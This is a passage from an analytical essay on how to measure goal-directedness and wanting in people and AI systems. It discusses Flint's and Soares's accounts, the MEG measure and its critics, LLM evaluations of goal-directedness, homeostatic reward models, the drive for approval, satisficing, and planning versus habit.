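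One of Flint's examples is a person working to make money. The starting states are all those in which the person is healthy and has that aim, and the target states are those with a high bank balance. The AI researcher Daniel Filan had asked whether the person's liver would then count as an optimiser, since the person needs it to make money. Flint answers that the optimising system is the person together with the economy, and that it makes no sense to ask which part is doing the optimising. This answers Filan's question, but it also makes the definition less useful for comparing people. If a company survives a lawsuit, a recession and the loss of its best engineer, Flint's account doesn't divide the credit between the founder and the lawyers.

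Ben fails Flint's test because his book would have gone unpublished if he had caught an earlier train. But Ana fails it too, because the definition requires a tendency to reach the target, and she has no tendency to end up published, whatever her starting point. She passes only for smaller targets along the way, such as getting to the workshop despite a rail strike or finishing a draft after losing a file. Flint's account is therefore mainly about reliable success, which is much better evidence of pursuit than a single success but isn't the same as pursuit.

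Flint's definition also includes things that pursue nothing in the ordinary sense. A tree cut down at the trunk may grow back, so Flint counts it as an optimising system. *Defining optimization* lists any system that merely settles into a stable state as a hard case for any definition, because such systems seem to qualify even though people usually care about surprising or impressive optimisation.

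### Steering around obstacles

Nate Soares defines wanting by a similar kind of robustness. Something wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle, whether or not it has feelings. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and filled itself with apples.

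Soares uses this idea to argue that the ability to succeed at long, difficult tasks more or less comes with wanting. The world is too large and surprising for anyone to plan such a task completely in advance, so whoever carries it out has to notice problems, find ways around them, and return to the same target. Someone who switches targets at every obstacle won't reliably reach any of them. *The Road to Wanting*, a later statement of the argument, gives an evolutionary version, in which many animals survived and reproduced better if their strategies worked against a wider range of obstacles.

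This supports Max H's side of the dispute, and ordinary examples are enough. Someone who completes a degree while working nights has steered around obstacles for years. However, the argument doesn't show what the person was aiming for. Soares makes this point about evolution. Early humans might have seemed to an outside observer to want as many descendants as possible, until birth control showed that they had wanted other things that used to go along with having descendants.

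It also doesn't follow that the steering serves one lasting goal. A chess program plans many moves ahead and copes with whatever its opponent plays, but it steers only within the game and does nothing if someone tips over the board. Or imagine an adviser who will tell anyone the best next step towards any goal. A client could complete a ten-year project by returning every morning, describing the latest setback and following the adviser's instructions, but the adviser would have helped just as readily with a different project. Soares could reply that the client and the adviser together still want something. That seems right, but then we can't infer anything about what the adviser wants from the adviser's skill at overcoming obstacles.

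People can also take up a goal and later drop it. A business might form to sell apple pies while they are profitable and close when they aren't, without trying to keep pie-making going. Many human wants seem to work like this. Someone may insist on a daily walk for years, enjoy it for its own sake, and then let the habit lapse once it stops doing them good. The pies may have been only a means to something the owner wanted throughout, such as money or a secure family, and this is often the case. But the vaguer the supposed lasting goal, the more behaviour fits it, and the less it explains why the owner did one thing rather than another.

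Ana's six years are good evidence that she wanted something for that long, but not that the same goal governs the rest of her life or will last through a seventh year. She may not count as wanting publication in Soares's sense, which, like Flint's, depends on bringing about the outcome.

### Predicting behaviour from a candidate goal

A measure that gives Ana credit for trying has to depend on her choices as well as her results. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals to something when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

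1. Choose the decisions to study and a candidate goal, written as a utility function.
2. Predict the decisions of an agent that has this goal, at every level of competence from hopeless to perfect.
3. Keep the level of competence whose predictions fit the real decisions best.
4. Measure how much better those predictions are than chance.
5. If the goal is unknown, repeat the calculation for other candidate goals and keep the highest score.

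For a single decision, the predicted probability of choosing option d in situation s is

P(d | s) = exp(β × EU(d, s)) ÷ Σ exp(β × EU(d′, s)),

where EU is the expected utility of an option and the sum runs over all the options d′. The number β stands for competence. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the agent almost always picks the best one. "Maximum entropy" refers to the reason for using this formula: of all the ways of behaving that achieve a given level of success, it describes the most random, so the prediction assumes as little as possible beyond the goal.

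The score is then

MEG = max over β of the average of [log₂ P(d | s) − log₂ (1/n)],

where n is the number of options and the average covers the choices the agent really makes. For a series of decisions, the bracketed terms are added together before averaging, and the value of each option has to take later choices into account.

MacDermott and colleagues use a mouse as their example. It stands in the middle of a short corridor, sees a piece of cheese at the left end or the right end, with equal chances, and walks one way or the other. Suppose it walks towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting β then also predicts 80 per cent, and the score is

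0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 − log₂ 0.5 = 0.28 bits.

MacDermott and colleagues give this as 0.19 because they use natural logarithms. The table adds other mice and a second candidate goal, being at the left end of the corridor.

| What the mouse does | How often it gets the cheese | MEG for "get the cheese" | MEG for "be at the left end" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always walks towards the cheese | 100% | 1 bit | 0 |
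| Walks towards the cheese 80% of the time | 80% | 0.28 bits | 0 |
| Picks a direction at random | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Always walks left | 50% | 0 | 1 bit |
| Always walks away from the cheese | 0% | 1 bit | 0 |

The mouse that always walks left is like Ben. It gets the cheese whenever the cheese is on the left, but assuming that it wants cheese doesn't help to predict its behaviour. A search over both goals gives it 1 bit for wanting to be on the left. The score in the last row is positive because avoiding cheese perfectly is as unlikely to be an accident as finding it perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who dislikes this result can make the score negative for agents that do worse than chance.

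To see how someone like Ana would score on the measure, suppose a draught carries the mouse to a random end of the corridor nine times out of ten, whichever way it walks. A mouse that always heads for the cheese now gets it 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a mouse that chooses at random. Although they succeed almost equally often, the first still scores 1 bit and the second 0.

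MEG also avoids one of the problems with code lengths in Wentworth's approach, because doubling all the utilities halves the best-fitting β and leaves the score unchanged. But the score does depend on the number of decisions. One choice between two options can add at most 1 bit, while ten such choices can add up to 10, so an observer comparing two people would need to use similar sets of decisions or divide each score by its maximum.

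MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a grid of four rows and ten columns. A simulated agent starts in one top corner and has to reach the other, while a wind sometimes blows it towards a cliff along the top edge. The best possible behaviour scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square. When they enlarged the goal to three squares, the score fell to 16.8, because success was easier and therefore weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. With four squares it rose slightly to 18.9. The score from the search over unknown goals stayed between about 32 and 35 throughout. The agent always headed for the nearest goal square, so a goal consisting of only the squares it headed for predicted its path better than the real goal did.

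Similarly, an athlete who would be happy with any medal may train exactly like one who cares only about gold, and a search over goals would probably identify gold as the goal of both.

More worryingly, an agent in the same grid that followed the best policy nine times out of ten and otherwise acted at random scored only 2.4 for the real goal. This is probably because the formula assumes that an imperfect agent makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas this agent blundered as often beside the cliff as elsewhere. People also blunder when the stakes are high. If Ana misses the deadline for an important prize because she misread the date, under the formula that could count as strong evidence that she doesn't much want to be published.

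The choice of what counts as a possible goal matters even more. If the candidates include the agent's own actions, then anything that behaves in a fixed way gets the top score, since its goal could be to do what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by looking for goals among the effects of actions. They also prove that if an agent can influence a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it must score at least as high for the nearer one. In their example, an agent that is goal-directed about next week must also be goal-directed about tomorrow. So an observer needn't wait decades to find evidence of pursuit, but a week of hard work may look the same whether it serves a lifelong plan or Friday's deadline.

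### Missing cheese and rival mice

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) criticise this measure in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, using variations on the mouse example. In the first, there is no cheese, so every path is equally good for a cheese-seeker and searching for cheese looks the same as wandering. In another, a stone that can't move replaces the mouse. In a third, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

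MacDermott and colleagues prove that an agent scores zero for a goal it cannot affect, contrary to Rajcic and Søgaard's first claim that, without some qualification, the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. The proof covers the missing cheese and, as Rajcic and Søgaard accept, probably the stone. In the black hole case, the mouse should also score zero if all that matters is whether it falls in, because both directions are then equally good. It could score more if the observer also records which side it fell in from, which is the sort of dependence on modelling choices that Rajcic and Søgaard have in mind.

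Their argument is stronger in a footnote, where they point out that zero is also the highest possible score in the grid without cheese. A mouse desperately searching for cheese and a mouse with no interest in it both get zero. MacDermott and colleagues had partly conceded this when they described the score as evidence and warned that a lack of evidence doesn't imply a lack of goal-directedness.

For humans this is a serious gap, since people often work towards things they can't affect. Someone who performs a rain dance every evening for a month is plainly trying to make it rain, but scores zero. In the draughty corridor, the mouse that always heads for the cheese scores a full bit as long as its choice makes any difference, and zero once the draught takes over completely, although its behaviour hasn't changed. An observer could avoid this by calculating with the dancer's beliefs about the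 weather instead of the facts, but would then have to find out what those beliefs are, and watching the dance may not reveal them.

Rajcic and Søgaard also ask what the mouse wants. It might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it might want to eat now or only to secure the cheese for later. These are different goals, but many of them would lead the mouse down the same corridor. Similarly, Ana might want to publish a novel, to earn a living from writing, or to prove her sister wrong. Experiments can separate some of these goals, for example by replacing the cheese with olives or offering Ana a well-paid job writing manuals. However, there will always be finer distinctions that nobody has tested.

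Their last example has two mice and one piece of cheese. The mice decide at the same time, and each can observe what the other decides. Each choice therefore depends on the other, so the causal diagram contains a loop, which the mathematics behind MEG doesn't allow. If the mice are competing, one that sees its rival walk away from the cheese has to work out whether the rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Game theory can handle this, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Most of Max H's examples are of this kind, because founders, athletes and people who are dating all pursue goals among others who react to them.

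Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective measure, because a score only describes how well a chosen model fits what it models. They accept that such scores may still be useful, and suggest observing how agents behave in realistic simulations. They seem right that the score depends on the choice of model, but their conclusion that it is therefore not objective seems a little too strong. Two observers who agree on the decisions, options and candidate goals will calculate the same score, much as two observers who agree on a baseline will calculate the same optimisation power. But they can't identify the right candidate goals from the behaviour alone.

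### How fully an agent uses its abilities

The mouse that finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time might have a poor nose or a small appetite, and MEG gives it 0.28 bits in either case. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by asking how fully an agent uses the abilities it has. Their measure is

GD = (R − R₀) ÷ (R_c − R₀),

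where R is the agent's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R_c is the best average result that someone with the agent's abilities could achieve. A score of 1 means that the agent makes full use of its abilities, even if the result is poor.

In one task, a language model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, and the model can measure each one as often as it likes, though every reading contains some error. When there are four blocks to choose from, a random pair averages 15 centimetres and the tallest pair about 17. Suppose a model's measuring skill would allow it to average 16.8 centimetres, but it averages 16.2. It has gained 1.2 centimetres over a random pair, out of the 1.8 its skill would allow, so its score is 1.2 ÷ 1.8, or 0.67.

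Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's measuring skill with a separate task that only required finding the height of one block. They then simulated how well the model would build a tower if it measured as carefully as it had in that task. In the spring of 2025, they tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all much weaker than today's best. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, but instead built a worse tower than it could have.

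The models ranked in roughly the same order across four main tasks. The order was also similar in a test where a tower collapsed during building and the model could give up or start again, except among Google's models. This suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model, at least when it is stacking blocks. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, but they stayed well below what its abilities allowed.

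The method assumes that a model tries harder on a small task than on a large one. If it also holds back on the small task, the estimate of its abilities will be too low and its goal-directedness will look too high. The score also reflects only the goal in the instructions. A model trained to give short answers may stop measuring to keep its answer short. Everitt and colleagues compare this to people and animals, who always weigh a task against background goals such as saving energy.

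*Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (2026) describes an agent built on small models that often stopped reasoning before it had enough evidence, and at other times reasoned at length for little benefit. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measured tendencies such as risk aversion separately from ability, and found that they predicted differences in performance between systems with similar abilities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the approach to more tendencies. It gives test items both a lower and an upper limit, which fits the idea that a tendency can be too strong as well as too weak. This is probably true of persistence, since someone can keep a failing restaurant open for too long.

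Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked inside a model as well as at its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate grids with walls. Its moves got worse as the grids grew larger and more cluttered, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key.

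The model had probably learned to associate keys with progress, much as someone may keep collecting professional certificates that no employer asks for, though an observer who saw only those runs might conclude that it wanted keys. Arghal and colleagues also trained simple programs to read the model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of the grid and some of the model's planned moves. The model's actions broadly fitted this map. Comparing behaviour with an agent's apparent beliefs begins to address the problem of the rain dancer, though so far only for one model in small grids.

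### What an observer would need to know about a person

No equivalent of that internal map is available for Ana, so an observer would mostly have to rely on what she does and says. To apply Flint's account, the observer would need to see whether she still reaches the target after many different disturbances, large and small. It would be unethical to burn her manuscripts as a test. Ordinary life supplies some disturbances, such as illness, redundancy or a new baby, but each person meets only a few large ones, usually when much else is changing. It would be easier to compare many aspiring novelists who suffered similar setbacks, but the observer would learn more about novelists in general than about Ana.

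Soares's test requires a record of a long project, such as a novelist's attempt to publish a book, that lists each obstacle and what she did next. Rewriting the book after a rejection counts as returning to the target. Starting a different book probably counts too if her target was to publish a novel, but not if it was to publish that particular one, so the observer should write down the target beforehand. To tell a lasting goal from a passing one, the observer would also have to follow her after the project ends or stops being rewarding.

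MEG requires the most detail, because the observer needs to know which options Ana had at each decision, which she chose, and what the others would have led to. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their measure can't be calculated purely from observation, because someone has to be able to try out different behaviour in the same surroundings. Researchers can rerun a simulated agent many times, but Ana can't relive the same six years, so an observer could only estimate what would have happened if she had written thrillers instead, perhaps from the experience of similar writers.

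The number of decisions is less of an obstacle. At 0.28 bits per choice, 25 choices give about 7 bits, which favours the goal over chance by more than 100 to 1. A diary covering a few months could easily contain that many. But as with optimisation power, almost any ordinary day looks impressive compared with random behaviour. It would be more informative to ask how much better the goal predicts Ana's choices than her habits do, or than the usual behaviour of people in her position. This only requires replacing 1/n in the formula with the probability that the rival explanation gives to each choice. The result would be negative if habit predicted her choices better than the goal did.

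The measure used by Everitt and colleagues would require separate tests of Ana's skills. An observer could offer her a good reward for revising one chapter well, then compare the result with the chapters she sends to agents. If she cannot reach a publishable standard even when she tries her hardest, the observer can infer little about her effort from her failure. It is difficult to make her try her hardest in the test, and to find a sensible equivalent of acting at random, since a random novel would be a meaningless string of letters.

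Psychologists already use simpler tests of persistence. Everitt and colleagues mention tasks in which each further reward requires more work than the last, and word puzzles, some of them impossible, in which the experimenter records how long a person keeps trying. These tests are inexpensive to run and don't require a model of the person's life. But they measure persistence at a task the experimenter chose, usually for well under a day, and someone who gives up on an impossible anagram after two minutes may have stopped because she wanted to get back to her novel.

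## Basic drives and whether they can be satisfied

Millidge exempted basic drives from the claim that humans optimise weakly. A basic drive is an inborn motive such as hunger, thirst, or the need for warmth or safety. Hunger is an odd example of strong optimisation, though, because a meal removes it. If every basic drive works this way, a person with a full fridge and a safe home has little left to optimise for. But some drives may persist even after they are met, and the wish for other people's approval is the most likely example. If so, Millidge's exception may cover much more of life than food and water.

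### A drive as distance from a set point

The body keeps quantities such as temperature and blood glucose close to levels called set points. Theories of learning describe animals as maximising reward, usually without explaining what makes anything rewarding. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) combines the two ideas by defining reward as movement towards the set points.

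Write hᵢ for the current level of each regulated quantity and hᵢ* for its set point. The drive is the body's overall distance from where it should be:

D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m),

where the sum runs over all the regulated quantities, and n and m are constants with n > m > 1. If a meal changes the body's state from H to H + K, its reward is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K).

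If n = 4, m = 2 and only energy is away from its set point, the drive is the square of the energy shortfall. The table shows how much the same meal, which provides 4 units of energy, is worth to four people.

| Shortfall before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 36 | 64 |
| 6 | 36 | 4 | 32 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 16 | −16 |

The third person gains nothing because the meal takes them as far above the set point as they were below it. The same meal would be a punishment for someone already at the set point, because it would move them away from it.

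Other needs also affect the value of the meal. If the hungriest person is just as short of water, the meal lowers the drive from 141 to 106, so it is worth 35 instead of 64. This fits evidence that hunger suppresses sexual behaviour in animals. The formula also implies caution, because a guaranteed meal is worth 64 to the hungriest person, while an even chance of a double meal or nothing is worth only 48 on average.

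The theory includes learning, so it also covers actions taken before the body's state has changed. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an experiment in which animals received a distinctive signal each day before an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the temperature drop shrank as the animals learned to warm up in advance. On the ninth day, the signal came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. A simple thermostat couldn't do this because it reacts only after the temperature has changed.

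In another experiment, thirsty animals learned to press a key for water delivered to the mouth but not for water piped into the stomach, although both quenched their thirst. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain estimates what food and drink will do for the body from their taste and smell, before digestion. These estimates can be wrong, which would explain why animals seek out saccharin, a sweetener with no calories.

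*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) extended the theory to the appetite for salt. *A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons* (2024) complicated it by separating the need for something from the motivation to get it, and linked the two to different groups of neurons. A single number is therefore probably too simple a measure of drive, because an animal can need food without yet being motivated to look for it.

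### Better food and rising expectations

People who have eaten enough still order pudding. To account for this, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus T to the reward from very tasty food, regardless of what the body needs. If a pudding contains the same 4 units of energy as the meal and T is 24, then eating it is worth −16 + 24 = 8 to a fully fed person. With the squared drive, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K), where K is the energy in the pudding. Here that is 3 units, so the person eats too much but still stops.

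*A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (Schultz, 2024) describes a process with no such stopping point. Certain dopamine neurons in the midbrain respond to the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it predicted. If someone expects a dinner worth 10 and gets one worth 12, the difference is +2. If the prediction then moves halfway towards the result, to 11, another dinner worth 12 gives only +1. To keep getting +2, the person needs a dinner worth 13, then 14, and so on until no better dinner is available.

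Schultz contrasts this with homeostatic reinforcement learning, in which errors bring the body back to a fixed point. The mechanism he describes could explain why a pay rise soon stops making people happier, and he thinks it may also produce restlessness and greed.

The evidence that people always want larger rewards is indirect. Monkeys and rodents repeat actions that lead to artificial stimulation of dopamine neurons, but nobody has tested this in humans. The stimulation also doesn't fade as the animal comes to expect it, whereas the dopamine response to ordinary food does. Schultz also admits that he goes back for good chocolate that is no better than expected, because people can simply like a reward.

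Both accounts could be true of the same person. Someone who has eaten enough stops wanting more food tonight, but may still want to eat at a better restaurant next month.

### What happens when the needs are met

Millidge's argument begins with the strong rewards that come from meeting bodily needs. In a numerical example, a person 10 units short of energy can gain a reward of up to 100 by eating, while a person 1 unit short can gain at most 1. Millidge thinks that people in rich countries are nearly always in the second position. Their bodily needs then have little influence on how they decide to spend their time, and Millidge calls this freedom slack.

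According to Millidge, when people have slack, they default to doing what someone like them is supposed to do, which they have mostly learned from their culture. This would explain why a social role can guide someone's whole life while food is plentiful, but stop doing so once it starts to endanger them. Learned ideas such as justice can also become rewarding in themselves, because the brain regions that evaluate rewards receive signals from the cortex, which represents such ideas. Millidge also links slack to boredom and the complaint that life lacks meaning, since in this view people find meaning in striving for increasing rewards under pressure.

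The satisfaction of basic drives explains why well-fed people pursue such different goals better than it explains why they would pursue them weakly. Once bodily needs no longer determine the goal, one person may drift while another spends eleven years on a theorem. Millidge even remarks that a well-fed person with plenty of slack might direct their planning at any strange goal.

The argument therefore needs another premise, that goals learned from culture motivate people less strongly than hunger does. Millidge provides one by claiming that the planning people learn is fairly weak and serves aims that are usually inconsistent. That may be true of most people most of the time, but hunger strikers refuse food for a political cause, so a learned goal can sometimes override hunger, the drive that Millidge treats as the exception.

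### Status and approval

Two of Millidge's readers objected that a fed person's rewards are not so weak. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's reward system, replied that people who are neither hungry nor cold still want social status. He put impressing one's friends in the same category as eating when hungry.

Jan Kulveit replied in six points, quoting from an earlier essay, *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, which Turchin and Denkenberger's *Literature Review* includes in its survey of theories of human values. Kulveit's first point is that evolution had to provide for reproduction as well as food and shelter, which probably left people with active drives such as seeking status. The second is that evolutionarily older processes in the body still supply important rewards. Kulveit also suspects that values people put into words often capture and redirect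 a deeper drive. For example, a compassionate person may encounter a movement with a theory of how best to care for others and end up recruiting for it.

Byrnes developed the objection in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* (December 2025), which describes an innate "Approval Reward". It is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. It feels good when the other person seems pleased and bad when they seem displeased. The reward spreads to similar situations, including ones where the other person is absent and one only imagines what they would think. Byrnes thinks it probably occurs thousands of times a day and leads people to seek credit, avoid blame and take pride in following rules when nobody is watching.

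Approval could sustain long projects. An 18-year-old who plans to become a doctor in 15 years has never been one, so past rewards for being a doctor can't explain why they sign up for chemistry. Byrnes argues that something must reward the first step now, and that it is almost always approval, real or imagined. Similarly, someone saving for a car is probably already enjoying telling their friends about the plan, even if they seem to be putting up with a dull month for a later benefit.

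Imagined approval plausibly explains why people who are fed and safe persist, but its frequency is a guess and the explanation is hard to rule out. If the saver spends the money on a party instead, one can always find friends who would approve of that too. A better test is whether people abandon sensible plans that everyone they admire dislikes. Byrnes's example is taking a highly paid job to give the money away, which became more common once a community formed that admired it. That fits the theory, but the community also spread the arguments for doing it, so we can't separate the effects of approval and persuasion.

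In reply to Kulveit, Millidge accepted much of the objection and agreed that gaining status is directly rewarding, but added that people nearly always pursue it through learned ideas, by living up to whatever the people around them value. The same drive can therefore lead one person to fast in a monastery and another to sell insurance. Millidge also doubted that status directly explains almost all human behaviour. Byrnes shared this doubt and gave the example of integrity, which a person may first value because others admire it and later practise even when sure that nobody will find out.

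*Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* instead suggests that evolution managed to make status itself a human goal, since people reliably learn to recognise status and plan around it even though what counts as high status differs greatly between cultures. Byrnes objected that this need not involve any single idea of status. A schoolboy may want to sit at the popular table at lunch and dream of being a film star at dinner without ever connecting the two. Byrnes suggests that both desires come from something like the pleasure of believing that other people like you.

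The exchange undermines the claim that fed people have only weak and scattered rewards, but it doesn't show that they optimise strongly for any particular project. A man who takes up sailing with friends who sail and poker with friends who play it may seek approval very persistently, yet give up each hobby by the time those friendships end.

It is also unclear whether the desire for approval can be satisfied. Kulveit's earlier essay treats status much like hunger, as something that part of the mind tracks and tries to keep in a desirable state. Researchers have begun to model other social needs this way. *Neural Mechanisms of Social Homeostasis* (2026) reviews evidence that social contact has a set point, which can shift with experience, and *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems* (2026) proposes a model in which both bodily and social needs have set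 points.

The desire for social contact seems possible to satisfy, since most hosts are glad when their guests leave. The desire for status is harder to satisfy because status depends partly on rank. If everyone in an office wants to be among its three most respected people, most of them will be disappointed however hard they all work. Still, many people turn down promotions, so at least some seem to have enough status.

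### Is an agent that guards its balance a maximiser in disguise?

Someone might defend the utility maximiser from the opposite direction, by arguing that even an agent that only wants to stay fed and warm is maximising something. Keramati and Gutkin prove a result that supports this. Suppose that the body starts with drive D₀ and eventually reaches its set points, and that each step into the future counts for γ times as much as the one before, with γ between 0 and 1. Then

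total discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive.

D₀ is fixed, so the behaviour that gives the most reward also gives the least deviation. For example, the person who starts 10 units short of energy could eat two meals and a snack, which lower the drive from 100 to 36, then 4, then 0. With γ = 0.9, the total discounted drive is 36 + 0.9 × 4 = 39.6, and the total reward is 96.0. Waiting one step before eating the same food reduces the reward to 86.4.

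Without discounting, both schedules would earn exactly 100. A schedule that first took the person to the edge of starvation would also earn 100, because the recovery would make up for every earlier loss. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals need to discount future rewards for reward-seeking to keep them healthy.

The next step in the defence is that a fed person may go hungry next winter, so an agent that tries to keep its needs met in the future can always do more. It could save money, buy a second farm and make friends in government. On this view, needs are never fully met, and a person who was careful enough about securing food would look like someone pursuing wealth and influence.

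How far ahead an agent should provide for its basic drives depends on how steeply it discounts the future. If its discount factor γ is 0.9 per day, a famine one year away counts for about 2 parts in 10¹⁷ as much as one today, so the agent wouldn't store any food for it. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, hunger thirty years away still counts for about a fifth as much as hunger today, so a pension makes sense. But each extra pound saved protects less than the one before, and earning it takes effort and reduces sleep, which also pushes the body away from its set points. Eventually, more work adds more deviation than it prevents, and the agent should rest.

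So the defence is right that such an agent can be a maximiser, but the agent can also have enough, because its total reward can never exceed D₀, which is 100 in the example. People who keep accumulating money long after they have enough to avoid hunger are probably after something else, and approval is an obvious candidate. The proof also covers only rewards that match the reduction in drive, so it doesn't apply to pudding. Keramati and Gutkin say that extending the theory to social rewards remains a key challenge.

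### Two ways to spend three free hours

Max H described food and comfort as constraints on a larger goal, and said that caring about them doesn't make someone a satisficer. Formally, a constrained maximiser picks the action a that maximises U(a) while keeping every need within an acceptable range. A satisficer takes the first action that keeps the needs within that range and brings U(a) up to some aspiration level.

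Suppose Ines and Tom are each compiling a dictionary of a different dying language. Each spends two hours a day on it, records two words an hour, and sleeps half an hour less than they need. Ines wants to record as many words as she can. Tom wants five words a day, enough to finish a school edition on time. Then their employers shorten the working day by three hours. The first extra hour each spends on the dictionary yields two words, and the second yields one. Any further work on it leaves them so tired that they lose more words the next day than they gain.

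| Use of the three freed hours | Ines | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | ½ hour | ½ hour |
| Extra work on the dictionary | 2 hours | ½ hour |
| Anything else | ½ hour | 2 hours |
| Words recorded per day | 7 | 5 |

Ines also rests, so an observer who sees her playing cards at ten o'clock can't conclude that she is a satisficer. How she and Tom respond when the work gets easier is more informative. If both get a recording device that doubles their speed, Tom needs only an hour and a quarter a day to reach his target of five words, half his previous time, while Ines keeps working for four hours. If Tom instead raises his target every time he reaches it, he will gradually start to behave like Ines, even though he never set out to do as much as possible.

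Max H is therefore right that meeting one's needs doesn't make someone a satisficer. The word "constraint" is a little too rigid, though. With the squared drive, the penalty is 1 for being 1 unit short of food and 100 for being 10 units short, so people can tolerate small lapses much more easily than large ones. Ines can skip dinner when an elderly speaker of the language is in town for one evening, but she couldn't do it every night for a week.

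The description also fails if the standard of comfort keeps rising. Ines might spend the first half-hour she frees up on sleep, then an hour on a nicer kitchen, and by the following year have no time left for the dictionary. Comfort would then be a rival goal, even if she still called it a constraint. The example only illustrates what to look for and is not evidence of how many people live like Ines.

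### Why people don't maximise genetic fitness

Hardly anyone optimises for inclusive genetic fitness, even though natural selection favours it and produced the basic drives. Inclusive genetic fitness is roughly the number of copies of a person's genes that reach later generations, both through their own children and through help given to relatives. A man who maximised it would spend his free time donating to every sperm bank that accepted him, but hardly any men do this.

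Soares's point about birth control gives the usual explanation, that people inherited desires for things that used to go along with having descendants. Byrnes adds that a person's fitness can be observed only after their death, so evolution could not have built in a reward for it as it could for feeling liked. Bodily balance wasn't selected for its own sake either. Keramati and Gutkin point out that survival may itself be a means to reproduction, and that parents sometimes sacrifice themselves for their young.

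One commenter in the discussion of status and evolution objected that the failure is only partial, because many people plan their lives around having and raising children. They may choose a partner, a town and a career for that purpose and keep at it for decades, which is strong, persistent pursuit of something close to fitness. But most stop at two or three children when they could support more, which suggests that they feel they have enough. Even parents of twelve would probably go on loving a child after learning that the clinic had mixed up the embryos, whereas a fitness maximiser would lose interest.

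## Planning, habit and learned shortcuts in human choice

A parent can raise three children well over twenty years while planning very little on most mornings. Packing lunches, walking to school and heading off an argument at breakfast all draw on what worked before. Millidge thinks most human behaviour works this way. Psychologists have spent more than a decade trying to separate planning from habit in the laboratory, and their results partly support both Millidge and Max H.

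### Searching the map or riding from memory

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge distinguishes two ways of finding a good action. Direct optimisation compares the predicted results of possible actions afresh each time. Amortised optimisation learns a rule from past situations and their solutions, then applies it to new situations.

Suppose Nadia cycles to a new job. She could spend five minutes every morning comparing the bridge (12 minutes), the ring road (18) and the ferry (25) on a map, or spend an hour one weekend learning the way over the bridge and then ride it without thinking. Over 200 working days, searching would take 1,000 minutes and learning would take 60, or 0.3 minutes per journey. The hour of learning is "amortised", meaning that it is spread over many journeys, as a loan is spread over many payments. After 12 days, she would have saved as much time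 as she spent learning the route.

In symbols, a direct optimiser in situation s looks for the action a with the highest expected utility, EU(a | s), and repeats the search whenever s changes. An amortised optimiser first fits a rule f, with adjustable settings φ, to a stock of past examples:

φ* = the φ that minimises Σ L(f_φ(sᵢ), aᵢ),

where aᵢ is a good action in past situation sᵢ, L is a penalty for answering differently, and the sum runs over the examples. In a new situation it simply does f_φ*(s). Expected utility plays no part in that last step.

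Then the council closes the bridge. If Nadia checks a map that shows the closure, she takes the ring road that morning and arrives six minutes later than usual. If she rides from memory, she reaches the barrier, turns back, and may well do it again the next day. But an out-of-date map would also send her to the barrier, because the quality of a search depends on the accuracy of the model it uses.

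A learned rule can be much more flexible than one memorised route. A courier who has ridden thousands of routes may take a good detour without planning it, because the road closure resembles others she has met. She struggles only when a closure resembles none of them. The examples also limit what a learner can learn. With unlimited computing power, a direct optimiser finds the best answer, while an amortised one finds the best possible summary of its examples. If Nadia had learned by copying colleagues who all take the ring road, more practice would only have made her better at riding the ring road.

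Many systems combine the two. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, searches through possible moves, using learned judgement to suggest promising ones and evaluate positions. Nadia does something similar when she compares only the three routes that come to mind.

Millidge links the distinction to one psychologists draw between model-based choice, which uses a mental map of what leads to what, and model-free choice, which repeats whatever earned a reward. The match isn't exact, because people can also acquire an amortised rule by copying others or by remembering the result of their own earlier planning. Evidence against simple reward-driven habit therefore isn't necessarily evidence of planning on the spot.

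### How Millidge thinks the brain combines them

Suppose Omar becomes a vegetarian after a year of living with vegetarian friends. In Millidge's account of the brain, three processes now shape what he eats.

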